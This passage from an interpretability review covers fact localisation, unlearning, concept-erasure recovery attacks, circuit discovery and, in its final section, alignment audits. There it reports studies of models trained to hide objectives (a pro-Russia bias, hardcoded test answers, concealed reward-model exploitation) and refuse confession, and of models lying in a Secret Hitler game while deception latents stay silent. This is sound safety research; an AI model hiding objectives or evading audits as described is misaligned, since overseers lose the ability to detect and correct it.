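Ablation also doesn't distinguish where a fact is stored from where it passes through. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a model with a dedicated memory module. Zeroing the module's contents reduced recall of facts almost to zero, and so did zeroing only the routing that selects among them. A fact can therefore remain in the weights after the model has lost access to it.

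### Choosing layers since then

Later work gives further reasons not to assume that a trace shows where a fact is stored. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. According to *Moir* (2026), instruction tuning moved the average peak in a Qwen3 model from layer 8 to layer 14. A single rule can also have several peaks. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that formulas and verbal descriptions of rules peaked in layers 2–4 of GPT-J, while specific instances peaked in layers 13–15.

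Causal tracing results sometimes match editing results when researchers average over facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two across layers in models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers with weak traces. Two other localisation methods agreed with tracing in both models, so the low correlation in Dream isn't specific to causal tracing.

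The practical gains from tracing seem modest. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on the multimodal model Gemma 3. The fine-grained generalisation score was 75.0 for layers chosen by tracing, 70.9 for the last three layers and 76.3 for layers chosen separately for each input. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chooses layers using gradients for the old and new facts instead of tracing.

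### Editing the lookup instead of the output

The strongest case for finding the mechanism before editing comes from tests of whether an edit lasts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish components that look up a fact from those that later extract it and turn it into an answer. They argue that methods based on effects on the output, including causal tracing, tend to select the extraction components, like layer 3 in the chain. If only those are edited, another prompt format might still reach the stored fact by a different route.

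In one study, researchers edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change which sport the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes. To find the layers that look up an athlete's sport, they trained probes for the sport and chose the MLP blocks where probe accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those blocks. When they switched to multiple-choice questions, these edits beat edits in other locations by more than 40 percentage points.

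They also retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the old answers after lookup edits, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. In early layers, probes could still decode the old sport almost perfectly after the tracing-guided edits, but much less accurately after the lookup edits.

This is good evidence that the choice of location can matter even when the edited answers look the same, but it is less clear how general the advantage is. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every athlete in one discipline, most locations did about equally well. Their other relearning tests were too easy or too hard to distinguish the methods.

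### Facts planted in known weights

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which weights store a fact, so when localised editing fails, researchers may have chosen the wrong weights. Two studies avoided this problem by planting facts in preselected weights. Both concern unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught two language models facts about fictitious authors while updating only a random 10% of the vectors that their MLP blocks can write. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. With four unlearning methods, the choice of vectors made no significant difference to the trade-off between forgetting the planted facts and retaining others (every p-value was above 0.3). Lee and colleagues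 conclude that unlearning doesn't require changing one particular set of weights.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They planted the personal details of invented people in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. To measure whether unlearning targeted the right weights, they calculated the probability that a random weight from the correct set showed more sign of targeted change than a random weight from outside it, where 0.5 is chance level.

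For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method suppressed the addresses well but scored 0.515. A method given the correct weights scored 0.915. Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked about each forgotten person 200 times. The method given the correct weights leaked the fewest email addresses, but for phone numbers and driving licences it was no more resistant than the best existing method.

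The two results are compatible. Changing any of many sets of weights may suppress an answer, while changing the weights that originally stored the fact may make the answer harder to recover. But Boglioni and colleagues' main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the informed method also used a different training objective from the others. Planted facts may also be more confined than those a model learns in ordinary training.

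Developers can deliberately confine knowledge in this way. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trains a model so that knowledge of a chosen subject goes mainly into designated weights, which the developer can later remove. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed biology knowledge with less damage to other knowledge than filtering out biology articles did. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed, and found less collateral damage in models whose representations overlapped less.

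### Facts that survive removal

Most unlearning leaves some of the targeted knowledge in the model. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that attacks recovered supposedly removed facts without supplying new knowledge, often more easily through questions that required several steps of reasoning. Testing with only direct questions could therefore miss facts that remain.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model facts one after another through repeated statements. Statements of facts that the model could no longer answer any question about still kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training. When the model failed, it usually gave the most recently learned fact instead, so the newer fact seems to have overridden the older one without erasing it.

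A removed fact may become more accessible without anyone trying to recover it. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), the loss on an erased fact about the Eiffel Tower fell from 8.91 to 4.85 in a small Qwen model after two edits to unrelated concepts. The fact's probability therefore rose from about 0.01% to 0.8%, compared with 95% before the erasure. The fact was still far from restored, but the change means that a successful check right after an edit may not hold after later edits.

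### Erased concepts in image generators

Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise in steps, guided by a text prompt. Developers may try to erase a concept, such as nudity or an artist's style, from a model. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between methods that steer generation away from a concept and methods that make the model less able to produce it. They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and, in the last column, unrelated concepts.

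| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised input | Completing an image | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

For the optimised input, Lu and colleagues searched for a text embedding that made the erased model produce the concept. In the completion test, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finished the image. UCE and ESD-x look effective with ordinary prompts but fail both tests. The more robust methods also damage unrelated concepts. STEREO resists the optimised input much better than it resists completion, so testing a method with only one attack isn't enough.

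In a later audit, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervened inside the model instead. They trained SAEs on the original model's activations, compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog", and selected latents whose response to the concept had weakened after erasure. They then built a fixed direction from the original model's responses and added it to the erased model's activations at every step, without changing its weights or the prompt.

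They tried six erasure methods on 13 concepts and could audit 67 of the 78 combinations. They counted a concept as recovered if this direction raised the detection rate significantly more than a random direction did, and by at least 20 percentage points more. This happened in 40 combinations. It happened in 26 of the 28 involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles or copyrighted characters and logos.

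The total of 40 is probably too high because it takes the better result from two ways of choosing where to intervene, which separately recovered 22 and 37, and because the researchers had already used some test results to adjust the method. After erasure with UCE, the intervention succeeded on 7 of 48 newly generated images of cats, compared with none for a random direction. The difference fell short of the researchers' 20-point threshold. In another sample, human raters found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for the random direction.

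Shi, Wei and colleagues also caution that the added direction carries information from the original model, and that it can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. A recovery therefore shows that the erased model can still respond to the concept, but not that its weights still store it. Likewise, if we deleted the fact from layer 1 of the three-layer chain and added 1 to v by hand, the answer would still be "Seattle", because layer 3 would copy whatever we had supplied.

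## Whether a behaviour has one circuit

When an edited or erased fact comes back, the model may have had more than one route to it. Researchers who study circuits usually expect a single route, and phrases such as "the indirect object circuit" imply there is only one.

### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) mapped how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On 99.3% of such prompts, the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one. The paper concluded that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. Some attention heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. Others move this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John" and copy "Mary".

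The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. These include the backup name movers and two "negative name movers", which make the names they attend to less likely. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with its average over prompts with the same template but three unrelated names. The average still indicates that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name. They left the MLP blocks intact, and the model fails if every MLP block after the first is removed.

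They judged the circuit by three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone performs the task as well as the whole model.
- **Completeness:** the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains nothing irrelevant to the task.

Their circuit did much better than a simpler faithful one, but failed the hardest tests.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, turn the first two criteria into numbers. Let m be the correct answer's lead over the wrong one, M the whole model, C the circuit alone and ∅ the model with every candidate component ablated. Then

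faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness uses the same formula but replaces C with the rest of the model. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, because nothing outside it can do the task.

### Automatic search

Later methods search a graph of the model's components. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP block, and each head has separate query, key and value inputs. Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, each head input and each MLP block has an edge from the token embeddings and from every component in earlier layers. An MLP block also has edges from the heads in its own layer. The final output has an edge from the embeddings and from every component, which brings the total to 32,491 edges.

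ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) tests edges one at a time, working backwards from the output. It replaces each edge's activation with the one from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge if the model's output distribution changes by less than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges at once. It multiplies the difference between each edge's corrupted and clean activations by the gradient of the task score, then keeps the k edges with the largest estimates.

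Edge Pruning and DiscoGP train a mask, which scores each edge to decide whether it stays. The training loss favours good performance and few edges. DiscoGP also penalises masks that leave the deleted edges able to do the task. It sets deleted edges to zero, so its subgraphs must work without activations from the rest of the model.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin et al., 2026) argues that circuit research rests on a hidden assumption, which it calls the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, that a unique or nearly unique mechanism implements each function. Benchmarks rely on this assumption when they compare a discovered circuit with one reference answer, or reward the smallest circuit as though smaller circuits must converge on the true one.

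The max(a, b) network violates the assumption that a behaviour has one circuit. With a = b = 1, ACDC deletes whichever unit it tests first and must then keep the other, so the circuit it finds depends on the order of testing.

### Every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks on Boolean functions, keeping the networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations.

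A simpler XOR network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Let h₁ = a + b, h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), and the output be h₁ − 2h₂.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One account is that h₁ detects "at least one", h₂ detects "both", and the output combines them into "at least one but not both". Another is that h₁ = 1 already means "exactly one" and the output copies it. Both accounts fit every row, but an intervention can separate them. Setting h₂ to 0 when both inputs are 1 changes the output, which the second account doesn't predict. Interventions don't always distinguish between accounts, however. Méloux and colleagues also found different algorithms that passed every intervention test on the same network, and single algorithms that passed at several different places in it.

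### Two subgraphs with 96 edges in common

Toy networks might be unusually ambiguous, so Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They ran DiscoGP on the indirect object task, then again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first subgraph. Both subgraphs chose the right name on every prompt. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared 96, or 4.1% of their union.

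Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. Two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 = 46 edges, so the real overlap is twice that. Without the penalty, it is much larger:

| Search | Edges in each subgraph | Shared edges | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the overlap penalty | 1,158 and 1,289 | 96 | 46 |
| Different random starts only | 897 and 971 | 292 | 27 |

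Without a penalty, the search selects many of the same edges each time, but the penalised run shows that this overlap isn't necessary. On eight other language and code tasks, pairs of subgraphs found with the penalty shared 5–11% of the edges in their union and were 91–100% accurate.

The two subgraphs differ more in their edges than in their nodes. They share 64% of their combined nodes, but each includes about 70% of all nodes, and two random sets of that size would share about 54%.

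Chen and colleagues then collected 20 subgraphs, which averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. Three random subgraphs of this size would share less than one edge on average, and 20 would cover about 14,300 edges, so the runs overlap more than chance would predict. The 11 common edges also solved the task with over 90% accuracy on their own. These edges look very much like a common core, although Chen and colleagues take the counts as evidence that the runs do not converge on one.

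### A circuit of three edges

Chen and colleagues extracted a three-edge path from those 11 edges. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), and then to the output. With everything else set to zero, the model chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

They argue that even these edges are dispensable. Deleting any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more. Deleting any two reduced it to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is puzzling because the edges form a single path, so deleting one should already disable most of it.

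Removing all three edges from the subgraphs already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded the three edges found no subgraph with an accuracy above 80%. Separate searches on prompts with each order of names did find accurate subgraphs without these edges, but separating the prompts makes the task easier. In prompts such as "Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to", the answer is always the second name, and in prompts with the other order it is always the first. A subgraph could succeed on either set by position alone, without detecting which name appears twice. There is therefore much better evidence that no single edge is essential than that the model can do the whole task without any of the three.

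### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect alternatives. There are 252 ways to choose five edges from ten. If the total effect of each choice falls into one of 200 narrow ranges, at least two choices must fall into the same range and have almost the same effect. With thousands of edges, the number of possible choices is enormous. Their proof needs several premises:

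- Deleting an edge removes one term from a sum, and normalisation plays no part.
- The edges' effects on the logits add up, apart from a small error.
- The model's answer leads by some minimum margin on every prompt.
- The subgraph's logits differ from the full model's by less than half that margin.
- There are more possible subgraphs than combinations of ranges, with a separate range for every output number on every prompt.

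The second premise is doubtful for subgraphs formed by deleting 96% of the edges, since linear approximations usually hold only for small changes. The fourth premise assumes much of the conclusion. Counting shows that two subgraphs must agree with each other, but they could agree on the wrong answer.

The last premise is also hard to satisfy. The proof counts one edge per component, or 156 for GPT-2 small. If no edge can shift an output number by more than the width of a range, there are only enough subgraphs to guarantee a match on about 20 numbers, such as the gap between two names on 20 prompts. The task has many thousands of possible prompts, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

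### Found or built

Training a mask may build a subgraph that works instead of finding one that the model uses. With 32,491 switches to set, training can combine the model's parts in many new ways, and setting the edges outside the subgraph to zero puts the model in a state it never normally enters.

The three-edge path looks like an example. Wang and colleagues identified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. In the three-edge path, the head's query and key inputs receive nothing, so it probably attends to all earlier tokens equally and lowers a name's score once for each appearance. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would have the higher score. If this conjecture is right, the path solves the task without the name movers or the heads that direct their attention.

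The two large subgraphs raise a similar doubt. If they were independent mechanisms, deleting the first should leave the second working, as removing a leaves b in the max network. Deleting the first subgraph leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, along with the rest of the model, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%. Either both subgraphs depend on the few edges they share, or the second works only when the rest of the model is silent. (DiscoGP's training objective also favours subgraphs whose removal breaks the task.)

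Mask training can't explain all of the variation, because methods without trained masks give varied results too. Changing only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer produced different circuits, which averaged 353 edges and 91% accuracy. Across the runs, 174 edges appeared in every circuit and 608 in at least one, so about half of a typical circuit was stable. EAP's circuits also changed when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts, but this is weaker evidence because those circuits performed poorly.

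How much the circuits vary also depends on what they must reproduce. With a loss based only on the task, the two most different Edge Pruning circuits had 6.4% of their combined edges in common. When the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 34%. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the whole distribution retains edges that are irrelevant to the task. But choosing between two names is also an easy test, and many subgraphs could pass it while computing different things.

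### One computation behind different circuits

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. The models had to copy a token that had followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. The researchers ran ACDC three times on each combination of five Pythia models and five word sets (four frequency bands and a mixed control), which gave 75 circuits.

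The circuits varied with word frequency, but only slightly more than they varied between repeated runs. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same condition shared 38.5% of their union on average, and two from different conditions shared 36.6%.

Edges that appeared in only one condition achieved nothing alone. When added to the edges common to all five conditions, they raised accuracy in Pythia-1.4B by 76 percentage points in their own condition and by 73 points in the others. Edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the same gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The simplest explanation is that the model has several interchangeable connections for one copying process, and each ACDC run keeps a different selection of them.

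A positive control supports this. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference in all six. The tests could still miss small differences, as well as differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

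They also explain that earlier studies may have overlooked this variety because many evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, even those the search deleted. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping the deleted connections raised the accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points.

In both studies, a discovered circuit is one of many possible selections, but the studies differ on whether the alternatives are different mechanisms. Each may be right about its own circuits. In ACDC's circuits, the deleted edges carry activations from a corrupted prompt. When Bayat Makou and colleagues set those edges to zero instead, the circuits' performance fell to near chance in Pythia models of 410 million parameters or more. DiscoGP's subgraphs have to work with the deleted edges set to zero, which may force them to use unusual routes. Showing that two such subgraphs are different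 mechanisms would require the kind of transfer tests that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, as well as low overlap.

### All subsets of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) exhaustively tested a smaller kind of circuit. Each question took two steps to answer. For example, getting from *The Lion King* to "Scar" meant first identifying the main character, Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This made the model prefer the first-step answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar") on 28 of 32 questions across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Replacing the activations of randomly chosen neurons never did.

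Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. The smallest subset that could change the answer to the Lion King question had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

Such alternatives were rarer when the model was confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory, partly because the cutoff was chosen after some of the results were known. Arithmetic may explain much of the difference, because if the neurons' effects add up, two separate subsets can both overturn the answer only if the whole group's effect is at least twice the lead. A larger lead makes that condition harder to meet, regardless of how the model computes the answer. The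 test also can't find alternatives outside the 12 neurons, and the neurons it identifies can change an answer but may not be the ones that normally produce it.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how much the choice of ablation matters. Setting 12 neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities, but replacing their activations with those from other capital-city questions had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons, but they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city.

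### Two hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues provide the best evidence that an ordinary language model can have a compact circuit. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". About 200 of the model's MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over four sentence patterns. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, but the 200 are counted per token position, so the same neuron at two positions counts as two.

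Two choices made the circuit this small. The first was to use the neurons' own activations, before the block's final matrix mixes them, which made circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from the coordinates of the block's output. The second was to use an attribution method called RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers for the current input and so needs only one backward pass. With both choices, circuits made of neurons were as compact as those made of SAE latents.

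The completeness score tests whether other neurons can also do the task. When Arora and colleagues replaced the 200 neurons' activations with their averages, the remaining neurons could not do the task, so the model had no separate group of neurons that could replace them.

The circuit is much less compact when measured in edges. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, it needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. This fits the results from GPT-2, where subgraphs shared more components than edges. The circuit includes only MLP neurons, with attention left running, and it covers only the choice between a singular and a plural verb in templated sentences.

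Small groups of neurons can matter in less rigid tasks too. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the same method found 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening five of the six groups changed the answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

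### Models trained to have small circuits

Developers can also train a model so that its circuits are small. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others.

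For 20 simple coding tasks, they trained masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a given loss. The circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones.
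2. An attention head later in the model uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

These circuits also come from trained masks, so they could in principle be artefacts. A second circuit allows a check that doesn't depend on the mask. It measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and cause the model to close nested lists incorrectly. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

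*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually. This was not true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary model.

Making a model sparser at a fixed total size makes it less capable, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They describe these models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between the two sets of activations, hoping to explain the ordinary model through the sparse one. Their results with this method are preliminary.

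Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue for changing the hardware as well, using fewer connections between more capable nodes. Their software analogy is a generalised additive model, y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where each feature contributes a separate term. Such a model can't represent the two-pixel contrast (x₁ − x₂)² without a further term for x₁x₂, and the number of possible interaction terms grows rapidly with the number of features. Seet and colleagues expect localised designs to be competitive mainly on smaller datasets. They also cite a training method that penalises long connections between neurons. This method made networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance, though so far only on small tasks.

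## What non-local representation means for auditing

An alignment auditor can show that a model has a concerning property, such as a secret loyalty or a habit of cheating on tests, with one clear sign of it and a follow-up test that confirms it. Showing that the property is absent requires knowing that the search would have found it if it were there. Claims of absence therefore depend far more on the assumption of locality, because a method that looks for one latent, at one token, in one layer can miss a property that the model represents in some other way.

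### How much a null result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that raises a false alarm on 5% of models without one. By Bayes' rule, the result changes this estimate as follows:

| Share of hidden objectives the method detects | Estimate after a positive result | Estimate after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 3% |
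| 30% | 60% | 16% |
| 10% | 33% | 19% |

If an audit detects 90% of hidden objectives, a null result is reassuring. If many of those objectives are distributed and the audit detects only 30%, a positive result still triples the estimated probability that the model has a hidden objective, but a null result barely lowers it.

Repeating the search doesn't necessarily help. If each search has an independent 30% chance of finding an objective, ten searches will all miss it only 3% of the time. But a method might always find the 30% of objectives that have a clear location and never find the rest. Its average detection rate would also be 30%, yet ten null results would be no stronger evidence than one.

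Behavioural tests have a similar weakness. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that a model hiding an objective throughout an evaluation leaves the same record as a model with no hidden objective. They accept behavioural evidence that a capability is present or that bias stays within certain bounds, but not that deception or a hidden objective is absent. They argue that laws and policies increasingly presume evidence of absence without saying how to check it. For example, the EU AI Act requires human overseers to interpret a system's output correctly but sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be, so a heat map could technically be enough.

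This argument rules out proof but not weaker evidence. A hidden objective may show in a model's behavior during testing, so a long clean record should still somewhat lower an auditor's estimate of the chance that the model has one. The argument also applies to internal evidence, since a detector that responds only to local representations gives the same reading whether an objective is distributed or absent. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap. They propose giving outside evaluators enough access to run probes and activation patching and to compare a model before and after training.

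### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) measures how often an automated auditor finds behaviours that researchers have planted. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or hardcoding the answers to impossible programming tests.

They taught each behaviour through either example conversations that demonstrate it or synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either ordinary fine-tuning on evasive answers or KTO, which also penalises confessions. These two choices give four models for each behaviour.

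The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target model with each set of tools.

The SAE tool used 50 fixed, general prompts. At each token position, it took the 50 most active latents in layer 50 of 80. A language model removed latents that were only about syntax, then discarded every position whose remaining latents did not share a theme. The tool could therefore reveal a concern only if a group of related latents represented it at a single position in that layer. It would tend to miss a weak signal spread over a whole reply.

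| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and simulated user messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and forced openings to replies, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool had another language model write up to 100 pieces of text, which the target model then continued without chat formatting. SAEs and the logit lens provided little benefit on any type of model. The logit lens applies the model's final output map to an earlier layer to see which words its activations favour.

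Two other activation-based tools did help on some models. One used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. The other steered the target along a direction associated with the start of a confession. On models that had learned from documents and had ordinary fine-tuning against confession, the five activation-based tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained with KTO, they averaged almost 4 points less than chat alone.

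SAEs were useful in individual cases. On one of the models, the chat-only agent identified the behaviour "scepticism towards AI regulation" in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs it succeeded in 8 runs, because latents about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the tools with generated prompts.

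### Why the SAE tool did poorly

AuditBench didn't vary how widely the model represented each behaviour, so it can't establish whether locality assumptions are to blame for the SAE tool's results. The activation oracles also read one layer and one token position at a time, so this restriction can't be the whole explanation. An oracle may benefit from receiving the entire activation instead of a short list of latents, but it also reads a different layer and produces descriptions that are easier to use.

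Other explanations do not involve distributed representation. General prompts may not trigger a behaviour that appears only when the user is an Anthropic researcher. The SAE also came from work on the original Llama model, so it may lack latents for something that later training added.

Sheshadri and colleagues' own explanation is a gap between tool and agent, where a tool supplies useful evidence but the agent fails to use it. On a model that hardcoded test answers, the SAE tool returned latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These were relevant clues, but the agent asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. Agents also ignored some tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without generated prompts, they never used it. Other tools distracted the agents. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults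 they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

An audit can fail because the tool found nothing or because the investigator didn't recognise what it found. Only the first kind of failure could result from a false locality assumption.

The success rates may also overstate how well audits would find diffuse behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an audit would flag a harmless model.

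### An audit in which SAEs helped

A 2025 auditing game run by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had a better outcome for SAEs. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. The model was also meant to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found it.

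The successful teams used SAEs among other techniques. The unsuccessful team also had no access to the training data, as Seth and Sankarapu mention, so comparing the teams doesn't isolate what SAEs contributed. Still, the game shows how a local method can help when there is an objective to find, since a latent that captures only part of it may be enough to suggest what to ask the model or where to look in its training data. The game does not show how often SAEs would miss an objective.

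### Deception latents that stay inactive during lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents labelled as deception respond when a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which some players hide which side they are on. The prompt gives the model the role of secret leader and an invented record of earlier rounds, and then the other players demand to know its side. All 38 models lied at least once, although the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30.

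DeLeeuw and colleagues found that latents in a Gemma model with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies they examined, though one labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned more than 100 deception-related latents up or down, but the model kept lying. Turning down latents about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the procedure could control an ordinary topic.

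DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong or that deception may arise from distributed computations. Both are plausible, since "I am a Snail" is an ordinary sentence and is a lie only because the prompt assigned the speaker to the Slugs. A latent that responds to text about deception would not necessarily detect this mismatch. Turn-averaged SAEs might capture it better, since they are designed to find properties of a whole reply, but this experiment used ordinary SAEs.

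Their second test used the pattern across all latents, without relying on labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. In two-dimensional plots of the latents' activations, the cases where it made the trade were largely separate from those where it refused.

This is much weaker evidence of a distributed deception signal than it may appear. Making an illegal trade is different from lying about it, so the two tests don't concern the same behaviour. The latents that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", which suggests the pattern may reflect the subject or wording of the prompts. The plots also don't give a detection rate for new cases. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, citing limited resources. The first test is still a good reason not to treat inactive deception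 latents as evidence of honesty.

### A small workspace across many layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) proposes looking instead at a small set of directions that, it argues, extend through the middle layers and hold the concepts Claude models are ready to put into words.

To find the directions, they developed the Jacobian lens. Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t. The lens measures how a small change there would affect the final layer's stream at the same token or a later one, t′:

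J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

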